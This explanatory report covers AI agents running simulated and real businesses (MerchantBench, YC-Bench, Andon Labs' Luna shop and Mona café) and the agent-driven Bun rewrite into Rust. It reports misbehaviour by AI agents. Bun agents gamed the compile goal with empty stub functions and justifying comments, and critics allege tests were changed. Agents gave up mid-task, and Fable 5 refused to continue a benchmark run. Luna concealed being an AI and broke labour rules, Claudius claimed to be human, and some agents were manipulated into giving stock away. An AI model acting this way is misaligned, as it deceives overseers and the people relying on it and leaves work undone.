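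The scores changed a great deal between versions of the study. The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital* reports earlier results in which Fable 5 made $47.15 million, Opus 4.8 $27.8 million and GPT-5.5 $21.3 million. All three beat the rule-based program, whose score has not changed. In the July 2026 revision, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 finished below the program, and GPT-5.5's best run ended with $33,000. Chen and colleagues give no reason for the change. According to The Decoder, Fable 5 refused to continue in one of the earlier runs, and Opus 4.8 answered some of its requests in the others, but this wouldn't explain GPT-5.5's fall. It would be unwise to conclude much from whether a model finished just above or just below the program.

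CEO-Bench results depend partly on the harness. Chen and colleagues used their own minimal harness because two open-source ones didn't manage context reliably over 500 days. When they put Fable 5 into Claude Code and GPT-5.6 Sol into Codex, both models did worse and took far fewer turns per simulated day. The researchers suspect that these products' built-in instructions, which are meant for programming, made the agents less active. The same model could therefore manage a company very differently in another harness.

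The job's length doesn't explain the failures by itself. In a 50-day version, none of the models that Chen and colleagues tried finished with more cash than it started with. Seven weeks may be too short for almost anyone to make a profit, though. Fable 5's best full run was down to about $626,000 on day 30, before its spending on growth began to pay off. But in the earlier version of the study, GPT-5.5 made a profit in 50 days. The short game still requires an agent to work out an unfamiliar market from scattered evidence, which seems hard for agents whether they have seven weeks or seventy. The full game became much easier for Claude Sonnet 4.6 when the researchers removed the competitor, which suggests that a changing market is another large part of the difficulty.

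CEO-Bench had no human players. Chen and colleagues estimate that the best possible result is about $2.2 billion. Their calculation assumes that the company wins and keeps every kind of customer, then multiplies the total by 0.49 to allow for friction. They present the figure as a rough guide, not as the result of a strategy anyone has carried out. So nobody knows how much an experienced founder would make at NovaMind, or whether they would go bankrupt.

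### People in the same job

*MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026) compares agents with people. Each player runs an online shop for 365 simulated days, starting with RMB 2,000 in cash, a deposit of RMB 1,000 and room for 50 products. The nearly 99,000 products to choose from, and the daily demand for them, come from records of 1688, Alibaba's wholesale marketplace. The shop holds no stock. When a customer orders an item, the shop buys it from a supplier immediately but receives the customer's money only after delivery and a further delay of up to a week. Refunds and bad reviews also arrive late, so a player may sell many more units of a faulty product before learning of the fault.

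Three people with no experience of running an online shop each played once, over five calendar days. Eight models each played three times in each of two harnesses, for 48 runs in total. The ReAct harness is minimal, while the Hermes harness adds planning tools, a lasting memory and "skills", which are reusable instructions that the agent writes for itself. The table gives averages. Its last column shows the share of twice-daily decision periods in which each player did anything during its least active 30 days.

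| Player | Final net assets (RMB) | Orders | Tool calls | Activity in least active 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 217,610 | 9,442 | 8,311 | 100% |
| Qwen3.7-Max, Hermes | 59,460 | 1,929 | 1,366 | 22% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Hermes | 52,930 | 3,251 | 4,831 | 66% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ReAct | 40,890 | 996 | 7,257 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Hermes | 35,560 | 1,808 | 1,138 | 32% |
| Rule-based program | 24,480 | 1,605 | 3,236 | 100% |

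The best combination of model and harness ended with 27.3 percent of what the people had. This result is more relevant to the argument about context than any NovaMind score, because the people and the agents started equally ignorant of the shop and had a year to learn about it. The people also had no professional background that could explain their lead, and experienced merchants would presumably have done even better.

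The people won by selling nearly five times as many items as Qwen3.7-Max, at a lower profit margin (35 percent instead of 47). They had a similar number of products on sale (49 on average, compared with 50), and their average order was worth a similar amount (about RMB 64, compared with RMB 61).

One reason is that the people got better at choosing products. In June the average product in their shops was in slightly more demand than 56 percent of the catalogue. By December and January the figure was above 80 percent, because they had adapted their range to the season. The agents' choices improved less, or less reliably. As their cash grew, the people also tried more expensive goods, and went back to cheaper ones when these experiments failed. GLM-5.2, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K2.6 stayed in roughly the same price range all year.

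Three people are a very small sample, and they worked from a dashboard, which may be easier to use than the agents' tools. Several of the researchers work for Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, but this gives them no obvious reason to exaggerate the human lead. The winning combination's results also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 55 percent of their average. These results date from July 2026, and Epoch AI's board game showed how quickly newer models can get better at learning from their own notes. Still, a difference of almost four times is too large to attribute to the interface alone.

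The harness mattered here too. Averaged over the eight models, agents ended with 53 percent more in Hermes than in ReAct, and Qwen3.7-Max ended with nearly three times as much. In each Hermes run, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote itself a guide to operating the shop, revised it 7 to 15 times and used it repeatedly. That is a form of learning on the job, but Hermes agents could also write and run their own programs, so the guides may not explain the whole gain. Kimi K2.6 did slightly worse with the extra tools.

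### Agents that stop working

A neglected shop in MerchantBench declines even if nothing goes wrong. A new product takes 14 days to reach full exposure to customers. After that, its exposure at an age of *a* days is

g(*a*) = 0.10 + 0.90 e^(−0.0092(*a* − 14)).

By day 100 the product gets about half its peak exposure, and after a year about 14 percent. An owner has to keep finding new products just to maintain sales.

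Many agents gradually stopped doing this. In the better of its two harnesses, Qwen3.7-Max took some action in 62 percent of its decision periods in the first quarter and 37 percent in the last. In ReAct, the share fell from 68 to 23 percent. It also spent more of its remaining effort checking for supplier problems and less looking for opportunities. Opus 4.7 behaved similarly at NovaMind, where it repeatedly chose to spend less, wait and protect its cash.

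In one run, Kimi K2.6 concluded on day 104 that its shop couldn't recover. It then did nothing in 355 of the 523 remaining decision periods, although it could still have taken useful actions. METR had seen the same behavior in o1, a much older model.

Giving up complicates the comparison with people because it is different from failing to gather context. Some of the human lead came from turning up every day. But persistence alone wasn't enough, because an agent can be busy all year without finding out what sells. GPT-5.6 Sol in ReAct acted in at least 99 percent of its decision periods in every month and made 7,257 tool calls, nearly as many as the people, yet it ended with less than a fifth of their assets. The rule-based program, which never missed a period, ended with even less.

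### Knowing whom to avoid

In YC-Bench, an agent spends a simulated year running a startup with eight employees and $200,000. It earns money by accepting contracts from six clients, about a third of which are hostile. Once the agent accepts a job from a hostile client, the simulator multiplies the work by at least three. This makes the deadline almost impossible to meet, and missing it costs 35 percent of the advertised reward. The hostile clients pay as well as the others, so the agent can identify them only from experience.

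The harness keeps only the last 20 turns of the conversation, but the agent also has a scratchpad, a memory file that it sees on every turn. If the agent doesn't write down which clients are hostile, it eventually has no record of its bad experiences and may accept another job from the same client. In two-thirds of the runs that He and colleagues examined, the scratchpad contained no list of clients to avoid. Half of the models accepted jobs from hostile clients more often than if they had chosen at random, and He and colleagues attribute 47 percent of bankruptcies to these clients.

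| Model | Notes per 100 turns | Average final funds | Bankruptcies in three runs | Experience with hostile clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.6 | $1.27 million | 0 | Listed them by about turn 25, but later accepted a job from one on the list |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.2 | $394,000 | 0 | Took 12 of their jobs and failed at all 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.6 | $103,000 | 2 | Went back to them without ever recording the pattern |
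| Grok 4.20 | 0.4 | $14,000 | 2 | Noted one client to avoid, then took a job from another it had never succeeded with |

He and colleagues found that scratchpad use was the strongest predictor of success. The three models with the most money at the end (Opus 4.6, GLM-5 and GPT-5.4) all used it fairly often. But writing many notes wasn't enough. In the table, Sonnet 4.6 wrote nearly as many as Opus 4.6 and ended with less than a tenth of the money. On turn 7 of one run, it wrote down a correct formula for checking whether a job was feasible and a rule to take one job at a time, then on turn 8 it accepted four jobs without inspecting them.

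The information was still available. The instructions warn every agent that some clients are unreliable, and a single command shows how many jobs have succeeded and failed for each client. Even an agent that had forgotten everything could check this before signing a contract. The agents that kept returning to hostile clients therefore failed both to record which clients were hostile and to check. In terms of the six steps, they had trouble with noticing and recall, so a bigger archive would not have helped them much.

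Keeping more of the conversation didn't reliably help either. He and colleagues varied how many turns four models had in context. Three did best with 30 turns and one with 20, and all four did worse with more. With three runs per setting, these results are noisy, but they fit the evidence that models use long inputs poorly. The models date from early 2026, and newer ones might handle more history.

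Notes can also preserve a mistake. In one MerchantBench run, Opus 4.8 concluded that removing weak products would help more customers find the remaining ones. Demand for each product in that simulator is independent, so removing one only loses its sales. The agent cut its range from 47 products on day 54 to three on day 322. A sceptical manager would have checked whether sales of the remaining products were rising. The agent did keep its notes carefully, using its memory tool 261 times over three Hermes runs and labelling its ideas as validated or rejected.

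Qwen3.7-Max misremembered the length of the game. On day 282 it expected the simulation to end on day 285, so it stopped filling empty places in its shop. It corrected the error when the game continued past that day. Opus 4.8's theory was harder to disprove because falling sales can have many causes, so the theory lasted for months. Beliefs that are hard to disprove are common in real companies, where a manager rarely sees what would have happened if she had chosen differently.

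### A year of bargaining

*E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen et al., 2026) measures whether agents improve at one skill during a simulated year in business. An agent runs up to four online shops and negotiates prices with suppliers. When its record reaches 120,000 tokens, the harness deletes roughly the oldest half, and the agent can keep at most 20 notes. Over the year, Claude Opus 4.7 lost about four context windows' worth of history, and GPT-5.5 lost 28.

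A buyer who remembers the price a supplier last accepted can open with a lower offer. Fan and colleagues examined 8,647 purchases in which an agent bought the same item again from the same honest supplier. Sixteen of the 18 models showed no clear sign of paying less as the year went on. The tactic was easy to learn, since the supplier follows fixed bargaining rules and the agent needs to remember only one price.

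Some of the 16 agents may have had little room to improve because they bargained well from the start. CL-Bench has the same problem with agents that begin near the top of its scale. That starting advantage is unlikely to explain all 16 cases, though, because the agents varied widely in how well they bargained. Qwen3.8-Max-Preview learned the most, but the same Alibaba team made both the model and the benchmark, so an independent test of that result would be useful.

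GPT-5.6 Sol earned the most in this simulation, multiplying its starting money by about 14. Yet it ranked 16th out of 18 at avoiding fraudulent suppliers, who make up roughly a quarter of all suppliers. In YC-Bench, Gemini 3 Flash also made a profit despite failing every job it took from hostile clients. An agent can therefore finish with a good balance despite learning little about the people it deals with, as long as it earns enough elsewhere to cover the losses.

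These markets are harsher in one respect than the office in Trainee-Bench, where colleagues never mislead the intern, but in other respects they are much easier to understand than a real company. Everything that matters follows a programmed rule, and most of it leaves traces in records the agent can search. A single quality score represents NovaMind's product, because Chen and colleagues found no reliable way to judge an agent's ideas for changing the product. NovaMind's chief executive has no staff to meet and no hospital buyer to take to lunch. An experienced human executive would lose much of her usual advantage there. The people who ran the MerchantBench shop were similarly restricted, with only a dashboard to learn from, but still ended with 3.7 times as much as the best agents.

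## A real shop and other projects run by agents for months

A real shop has most of what the simulators leave out, including late employees, rent, walk-in customers and months that pass in real time. In the spring of 2026 Andon Labs, the company behind Vending-Bench, put an agent called Luna in charge of Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district. The shop's run comes close to the six months that Ngo's fair test would require, though the business is tiny.

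### Luna's job

The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* (2026) reports that Andon Labs signed a three-year lease, gave the AI agent Luna $100,000, a company card and internet access, and told it to open a shop and make a profit. Luna designed the brand, set the prices and opening hours, commissioned a mural and chose the stock, which includes books, candles, prints and games. It watches the shop through security cameras and deals with suppliers and customers by email and telephone. It also registered the business for waste collection and had an alarm system installed, according to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026).

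The shop still needs human staff. Luna advertised on the job site Indeed, held about 20 interviews with its camera off, and offered some applicants work after a single call of 5 to 15 minutes. It turned down computer science and physics students because they had no retail experience. It didn't always say it was an AI unless an applicant asked. The employees reach Luna over Slack, a workplace messaging service, and earn $22 to $24 an hour, according to Spider's Web's *Jedyny taki sklep na świecie. Żabka Nano przy tym się chowa* (2026), which draws on a New York Times report.

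In *On Running a Real Business*, an early post, Luna described making dozens of decisions a day, most of them without human input. That week it had ordered tinned seafood and greeting cards, agreed to sell art on consignment and changed the rota. When a checkout tool broke, it asked its "Board", the people at Andon Labs. This is the agent's own account and deserves some caution, but press reports describe much the same powers. The Next Web, however, claims that every important decision has followed a human prompt. That seems too strong, since Luna chose the stock and the staff.

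Luna relies on people in several ways. Andon Labs formally employs the workers and guarantees their pay. A monitoring system compares Luna's behaviour with its instructions and alerts the lab when Luna breaks a rule, and the lab's staff can then step in over Slack. etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026), an article on a German retail news site, reports that they have had to intervene several times because Luna didn't reliably follow labour law unless the shop's workers watched out for it themselves. The shop's record therefore reflects the work of both Luna and its supervisors, and would presumably be worse without the supervision.

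The model behind Luna has also changed. Early reports name Claude Sonnet 4.6. Luna was running on Claude Opus 4.8 when it recommended dismissing an employee, according to an Andon Labs post that NDTV's *For The First Time, AI Boss Fires Human Employee At US Store* reproduces, and on Claude Fable 5 during an incident in July. Luna keeps what it learns about the shop in a searchable memory or, for a while, in its context window, so a new model can use whatever the old one wrote down. If Luna managed better in August than in April, it would be hard to tell whether it had learned from experience or Andon Labs had given it a better model.

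Andon Labs' businesses also divide the work among several agents. A lead agent acts as chief executive, while others handle purchasing, customer messages and deliveries, according to Fortune (2026). This keeps each agent's record shorter, but the lead agent learns what the purchasing agent has found out about a supplier only if the purchasing agent passes it on. This is the difficulty of merging knowledge across copies discussed earlier.

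### Five months of trading

KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported soon after the opening that Luna predicted a profit within three months and that the founders thought this unlikely. The founders were right, and the shop's bank balance fell from $100,000 in March to $61,186 five months later, according to NDTV, which cites Time. According to etailment, the shop took in about $20,000 in revenue, and Andon Labs paid Anthropic about the same amount for the AI itself.

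These figures must be incomplete. If the balance fell by about $39,000 while $20,000 came in, about $59,000 went out. Five months' rent at $7,500 a month is $37,500, and the AI bill brings the total to $57,500. That would leave only about $1,300 for wages, stock, building work and the mural. Unless the landlord waived some months' rent, Andon Labs must have paid part of the costs from another account, and the real loss is larger than the fall in the balance.

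Sales of about $4,000 a month cover little more than half the rent. The $20,000 AI bill is also high, enough to pay an employee $23 an hour for about 40 hours a week over the whole five months.

The shop's pricing and stock explain some of its poor sales. Luna charges $48 for *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*, a history that normally sells for $25. The products have no price labels, so customers have to pick up a telephone and ask Luna, who may quote $28 for a mug or $14 for a handful of pistachios. One employee said that Luna keeps ordering candles, in every size and scent. A reporter from the news site SFGate found no customers on a visit in September, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

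The loss is still weak evidence about Luna's ability, because nobody ran a second shop with a human manager for comparison. Plenty of people would lose money selling candles and art prints at that rent. MerchantBench's three human shopkeepers did very well, but they had no rent or staff to pay. Andon Labs says it never expected a profit. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the shop except to market the company behind it. An owner who gains from press coverage can tolerate losses and odd stock that would worry an ordinary shopkeeper.

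### Late for 17 of 23 shifts

Individual decisions are more informative than the balance, and Andon Labs has described one in detail. Luna wrote an attendance policy after the shop opened but later lost track of it. Meanwhile, one employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts over a period of months. Andon Labs eventually asked Luna to search its memory for its policies and assess whether the employee was still a good fit.

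Luna first recommended a formal warning, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Boss Fires Employee for Being Late 17 Out of 23 Shifts*. It recommended dismissal only when Andon Labs asked it to think harder about whether the employee suited the job. The lab's staff reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Luna had advised them to dismiss the employee in a conversation, according to Pirate Wires' *the first human fired by ai* (2026).

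Accounts differ on what Luna had done before that. The Next Web describes months of escalating warnings and extra training, whereas etailment reports 27 recorded late arrivals without a warning. The 27 may include other employees, or the two articles may define a warning differently. Neither article describes any real consequence for the employee until Andon Labs intervened.

Of the six steps in gathering context, Luna managed to record the policy but failed to recall it. Andon Labs names poor memory as one of the biggest causes of Luna's mistakes, because information sometimes drops out of its working context. Lateness is also hard for such an agent to notice, because each late arrival is trivial and takes up only one message and one friendly reply. It matters only when it is repeated, and an agent that has lost the earlier messages will notice the repetition only if it has kept a count.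 Most of the YC-Bench agents failed in the same way when they kept no list of hostile clients. A person running the shop would hardly need a policy or a tally to notice the pattern, because she would be annoyed by the fifth late opening.

Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, said that a human boss would probably have dismissed the employee much sooner. This is a plausible guess, but there was no human-run shop to compare with.

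Memory can't be the whole explanation, because Luna still proposed only a warning after Andon Labs had told it to look up its own policy. Then in July, an employee told Luna that they would be half an hour late, went silent, and opened the shop 91 minutes late. Luna replied "no stress, get here safe" and logged the matter as "no issue", though it only had to compare two times to see how late the employee was. News Anyway places this incident after the dismissal, so whatever Luna had recorded about that case did not make it stricter. This fits Patel's argument that models don't improve with feedback as an employee would. But it was one incident, and a different model was running the shop by then.

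Luna's leniency may be a matter of temperament more than knowledge. ezyang says coding agents behave as assistants, and an assistant's agreeableness could easily carry over to managing people. Petersson thinks the kindness is good, and mentions tests in which more ruthless models made more money. A chief executive might also choose to be lenient, but would normally know how often the employee had been late.

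Andon Labs also replayed the dismissal on seven leading models and said that most would have done the same as Luna. This helps check whether Luna's recommendation was unusual, but it shows much less about running a shop. Like the agent with the centrifuge briefing file, a model in a replay starts with a case that somebody has already recognised as a problem, whereas the hard part in the shop was noticing over several months that there was a decision to make.

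One of the remaining employees told Pirate Wires that the dismissed colleague had been unreliable and a really strange person to work with. A manager who talked to the employee regularly would probably have heard this within weeks. The employee described Luna as "a damn near non-entity" and the job as the easiest he had ever had. Spider's Web reports that Luna does contact its staff regularly and politely. But executives learn much of what they know from conversations with subordinates that go beyond scheduling, and polite messages about shifts may never lead to those conversations.

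### Which mistakes came from missing context

Luna's errors have different causes, though newspapers tend to list them together. One way to sort them is by whether giving Luna the relevant fact at the right moment would have prevented each one.

| Mistake | Would the missing fact have prevented it? | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Lost the staff rota the day after opening, then emailed every employee asking someone to come in | Yes | Lost context |
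| Produced a slightly different logo for each product | Probably, if Luna had saved one image and reused it | Lost context |
| Left its attendance policy unenforced for months | Partly, since it still proposed only a warning | Lost context and poor judgment |
| Logged a 91-minute late opening as "no issue" | No, it knew the times | Poor judgment |
| Ordered 1,000 toilet-seat covers for the staff toilet and put 999 on sale | No | Poor judgment |
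| Priced a $25 book at $48 | Probably not, because the usual price is easy to look up | Poor judgment |
| Broke labour-law rules unless staff objected | No, the law is public | Poor judgment or carelessness |
| Chose a painter in Afghanistan for the shop front | No | Apparently a slip in a website's location menu |

Only the first three rows directly concern whether an agent can gather context over weeks. The sorting involves some guesswork, because an agent that has lost half its records can look foolish when the real cause is hidden. Luna may have priced the book badly because it had forgotten how slowly earlier expensive books sold. Still, avoiding several of these mistakes required no knowledge of the shop, so a perfect memory would not have made Luna a good shopkeeper.

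The rota is the clearest case of lost context, and Spider's Web reports that scheduling errors later closed the shop for several days. The problem should also be among the easiest to fix. An executive doesn't memorize a rota either but checks a calendar, and a harness could show Luna the week's shifts every morning. The attendance policy is harder because nobody can predict which morning it will matter. A reminder to check every policy before every reply would be expensive and would soon fill the context window with text that is usually irrelevant.

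In June, John Torous and Jill Noorily, two doctors from the digital psychiatry division of a Boston hospital, tried to buy two mugs from the shop. Customers order by talking to Luna on a telephone, but Luna was offline, and the employee in the shop wasn't authorised to take any payment. The doctors then exchanged emails with Luna for about two weeks. Luna sent payment links that failed and contradictory instructions, and sometimes didn't reply, and the mugs were broken when they arrived.

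The contradictory instructions could well be a memory problem, if Luna answered each email without seeing the earlier ones. The employee's lack of authority is a different problem. Luna kept control of sales, so when it went offline, the shop could not sell a mug to a customer who was there. Executives also pass on context so that the business works when they are away. By June the shop had been open for about two months, and a human owner who was ever ill or on holiday would have learned quickly that somebody else must be able to take money.

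### Mona and the eggs

In mid-April, Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm run by an agent called Mona, which used Google's Gemini. Human baristas make the coffee. Nextgov's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026) describes a café that looks ordinary from the street and sells toast, sandwiches and cinnamon buns. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* reported in May that the café had made more than $5,700 in sales and had less than $5,000 left of its original budget.

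Mona did well at opening the café. It worked through the lease and the food registration, found suppliers, drew up a menu and hired the baristas. Sensemaker, a commentator on social media, says the café made 44,000 Swedish kronor in sales in its first two weeks, roughly in line with Daily Sabah's figure. Sensemaker argues that an agent can complete all the set-up tasks and still lack judgment once it has to respond to feedback from cash, stock, staff and customers. Sensemaker is a weak source, but the distinction is a good one. A model can learn how to register a food business from its training or look it up, because the authorities have written down the procedure, but it can only learn how much bread a particular café needs on a Tuesday from that café's own trading.

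The best-known mistakes come from the first week. According to Andon Labs' own account, quoted by Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, Mona ordered 120 eggs although the café has no stove. When the baristas pointed this out, Mona suggested using the high-speed oven, and they explained that the eggs would probably explode. Because fresh tomatoes were going off, Mona also ordered 22.5 kilograms of tinned ones for the sandwiches. The baristas eventually put Mona's stranger purchases on a shelf where customers could see them and called it the "Hall of Shame".

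The missing stove is a small example of the context an agent can lack. Most cafés that buy eggs can cook them, so Mona assumed this one could too and didn't ask what equipment the kitchen had. A new human manager would have seen the kitchen on the first day, but an agent without a body has to think to ask about it or wait for somebody to complain.

The baristas did complain, so Mona learned the fact from people who knew it. The next suggestion showed poor judgment, since Mona didn't need to know this particular café to see that eggs might explode in such an oven. The tinned tomatoes also showed poor judgment. Mona had correctly noticed that the fresh ones were spoiling, but its solution to the storage problem ruined the sandwich.

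It is harsh to judge anyone on their first week, since new human managers also order the wrong things. A better test would be whether Mona's orders improved over the following months, as the MerchantBench players' choices did. We can't tell that from sales and cash figures, because a café's takings also depend on the weather, the location and how many people come to see the AI.

### From Claudius to Luna

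Andon Labs and Anthropic had tried a smaller version in 2025. In the first phase of Project Vend, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a mini vending machine in Anthropic's San Francisco office for a month. It was told to make a profit by stocking popular products from wholesalers (Vending Market Watch, *Can AI run a successful vending business?*, 2025). The agent, called Claudius, lost money. Staff talked it into selling tungsten cubes, a heavy novelty item, at a loss. At one point it claimed to be a human in a blue blazer.

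For the second phase, the companies gave Claudius newer models, a customer database, inventory tools and a better web browser. They also made a second agent, Seymour Cash, its manager, according to a summary by IntuitionLabs. The business expanded to New York and London, and the loss-making weeks largely disappeared.

That improvement is encouraging for agents that keep their context outside the context window, because a customer database and a stock list hold the facts that a busy shopkeeper forgets. But the models, tools and management all changed together, so nobody can say how much the better records contributed. The shop also had favourable conditions, since it sold to office workers already in the building and presumably paid no commercial rent. Luna runs on newer models than Claudius did and still loses money on Union Street, where it has to attract strangers.

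According to The Next Web, the two experiments show agents getting better at commerce but not at judgment. Andon Market hardly supports the claim about commerce. There is more evidence for the claim about judgment, because Anthropic found that even the improved Claudius was worryingly naive about contracts, security threats and impostors.

Other agents from Andon Labs had similar trouble. The company's *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) says that none of its agents had made a meaningful profit, even with regular help from staff. In one case, a customer found nothing he wanted in stock and asked an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4 to sell him credit for a future purchase. The agent agreed to sell it at its "Happy Hour" price, in effect borrowing money from him at a terrible rate. It was also including a trust score and a business score in every message because a customer had asked it to, and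 it seemed to prioritize those scores over profit. At the Wall Street Journal, where Andon Labs had installed another vending machine, reporters manipulated the agent running it into giving away its entire stock.

These agents knew what they had been told and by whom, so their gullibility was not a failure of memory. A better memory would help a little, because an agent that remembered being fooled could be warier of the same person next time. But it could also make things worse if the agent records self-serving claims as facts, because it will still be acting on them weeks later. An executive hears many such claims from subordinates and suppliers over the months, and she discounts them as she goes. With the trust and business scores, a customer's request even became, in effect, a line in the shopkeeper's instructions.

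## Software projects that agents sustain for days or weeks

Agents have a much better record with long software projects than with shops. The most impressive case so far is the rewrite of Bun, a widely used program for running and packaging JavaScript code. In May 2026, one engineer and a large team of agents converted it to a different programming language in 11 days. The engineer estimates that three people who knew the code thoroughly would have needed about a year to do it by hand.

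The engineer is Jarred Sumner, who created Bun and works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. He describes the work in detail in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026). His account is also good publicity for Anthropic's model, a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5, but the code is public, so outsiders have been able to check parts of the account.

### Eleven days on Bun

Sumner had written Bun in Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory by hand. A program that releases the same piece of memory twice, or keeps using it after releasing it, can crash, and Bun had many bugs of this kind. In most Rust code, the compiler, which turns source code into a program the computer can run, rejects such mistakes. Sumner wanted to port Bun to Rust, keeping its structure and behaviour the same.

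The Zig version had 535,496 lines in 1,448 files. At perhaps ten tokens a line, that is about five million tokens, so no agent could have held all of it in a context window of one million.

Sumner began by spending about three hours discussing with Claude how each pattern in the Zig code should look in Rust. Claude turned the conversation into a porting guide. In *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Gergely says the guide is 600 lines long. One of its rules banned the usual Rust libraries for files and networks, because Bun handles those itself. Other agents then went through every data field in the code, worked out how long the program needed the memory behind it, and listed the answers in a table. Sumner read the guide and the table, then tried the method on three files before starting on the rest.

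He ran about 50 workflows, each of which gave agents tasks from a list. Typically one agent did a task, two others reviewed the work and a fourth applied their corrections. At the peak, about 64 agents worked at once, 16 in each of four copies of the code.

| Stage | Where the list of tasks came from | What the agents had to achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | The 1,448 Zig files | Rust files that match the originals and follow the guide |
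| Compiling | About 16,000 compiler errors | No errors |
| First commands | Crash reports, sorted by command | Each command runs |
| Local tests | Failing tests on one machine | The tests pass |
| Full tests | 972 failing test files at first | Every test passes on all six platforms |

When the agents finished the translation, none of the Rust code worked yet, but from then on the compiler and the tests produced an up-to-date list of what was left to do. An agent that started on the sixth day needed to know very little about the first five, because it could read the error, the Rust file, the Zig original and the guide. Agents saved their work as commits, which are recorded changes to the shared code, and made 6,502 of them, not counting merges.

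The reviewers worked in separate context windows, did not see the first agent's reasoning, and were told to assume that the code was wrong. One reviewer caught a mistake in new code that compiled and looked plausible. The code passed a piece of memory to another library to release later but also released it immediately, so the same memory would have been released twice.

The agents read about 78 billion tokens, roughly 113 for each of the 690 million they wrote. About 92 percent of the input was text that the model had already processed, because the harness resends the record at every step. At Anthropic's public prices, the port cost about $165,000.

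### What the engineer did

Sumner spent most of the 11 days reading the agents' output and looking for problems. When he found one, he generally had Claude change the workflow's instructions instead of correcting the code by hand. Two minutes into the main translation, agents that shared a copy of the code began to set aside or erase one another's unsaved work, so he banned the commands that caused this.

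Later Sumner asked for code that compiled, and agents replaced the functions that caused errors with empty stand-ins. They also wrote long comments to justify their workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem went away within a few hours. The compiler could not have caught it, because empty functions compile, so somebody had to know that a program full of them wasn't what the project was for.

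He made his most important decisions before the agents started. He chose to port everything at once because he had moved a large piece of JavaScript software from one language to another by hand and concluded that doing it in stages creates temporary code that may never go away. He also kept the old structure so his team could still maintain the program. He based these decisions on his five years with Bun, and the agents received them as instructions.

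### After the merge

On 14 May, every test passed on all six platforms. The Linux suite alone had 60,624 tests with almost 1.4 million individual checks. Sumner confirmed that the tests were really running, tried some commands himself and merged the port into Bun's main code.

By July he knew of 19 regressions, things that had worked in the Zig version but broke in the port, and the team had fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, Rust removes a certain kind of check from the finished program, along with any work done inside it. One such check also added a file to a list, so the released version never added the file.

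Another regression looks more like lost context. In the relevant case, the Zig code set aside space for long filenames in blocks of at least 2,048, but an agent wrote 64 in the Rust version. This lowered the limit on long filenames from 8.4 million to 270,272, and Bun crashed when some real projects exceeded it. The agent had left a comment in the right place saying the number was a stand-in until a later phase, but no later agent acted on it. Luna's attendance policy failed in much the same way.

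In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Andrew Kelley (2026), who created Zig, asks why a test suite that had let so many bugs through in Zig should be good enough for a million lines of code that nobody had reviewed. He has fallen out with Sumner, but the question is fair. Part of the answer is that a port mostly has to match the old program, and that the Rust compiler catches many errors the tests had missed. Still, all 19 regressions got past both the tests and the compiler. Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust* reports that critics claim some tests were changed so that the Rust version would pass. Sumner says that no tests were skipped or deleted, but that doesn't address whether any were changed.

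The port works in practice. Willison (2026), in *Claude Code uses Bun written in Rust now*, found the names of 563 Rust files from Bun in his own copy of Anthropic's coding agent, so Anthropic was already shipping the port to customers. Prisma, a company whose hosting service uses Bun, ran the same script on the old and new versions to look for a memory leak. The old version passed 900 MiB of memory after about 96 rounds, and in a longer run its memory use kept growing until the system stopped it. The new version peaked at about 118 MiB over 4,096 rounds.

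Finishing the release took much longer than the port. The first stable version in Rust came out on 20 August, according to *Bun 1.4* (jarred, ciro and colleagues, 2026), 98 days after the merge. Piirainen, in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, lists missed release dates starting on 7 July. The release also added many features and fixed more than 2,900 issues, so the port wasn't the only cause of the delay. Lockwood (2026), in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, points out that the $165,000 apparently excludes the test servers, and it can't include any of the work after the merge. He suggests a total approaching $800,000, but that assumes a hypothetical cost of $10,000 a day.

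Agents were proposing changes faster than the team accepted them. Lockwood counted 1,277 open proposals from Bun's automated account on 9 July and 2,475 on 27 July. By mid-August the project had more than 5,000 open proposals from all sources, according to Piirainen. METR's maintainers took 3.5 minutes to mark a solution. At that rate, one person would need about 290 hours, or more than seven working weeks, to review 5,000 proposals. Agents can do some of the reviewing, but whether a change belongs in Bun depends on what its owners want the project to become.

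### A browser and a compiler

Bun's agents had a working program to copy. Two earlier projects started without one.

Cursor, which makes a code editor, wanted to see how far agents could get with projects that typically take human teams months. Its post *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes running hundreds of agents at once on a single project. The agents worked on a web browser for close to a week and wrote over a million lines of code, according to an abridged copy of the post. Planning agents created tasks and worker agents carried them out (Willison, 2026). At the end of each cycle, a judge agent decided whether the project was complete.

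*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes a similar job that Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, gave to 16 agents using Claude Opus 4.6. Carlini asked them to write a compiler for the C programming language that could build the Linux operating system, and they managed it for three types of processor. According to a summary by another blogger, *Link* (2026), the compiler can also build the database programs SQLite and Postgres, but Carlini could not fix all of its limitations.

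| | Cursor's browser | Anthropic's C compiler | Bun port |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made public | January 2026 | February 2026 | May 2026 |
| Agents at once | Hundreds | 16 | About 64 |
| Duration | Close to a week | Two weeks | 11 days, then 98 to a stable release |
| Size | Over 1 million lines | 100,000 lines | 535,496 lines of Zig, ported in a change of about 1 million lines |
| Cost | Trillions of tokens | About $20,000 | About $165,000 before the merge |
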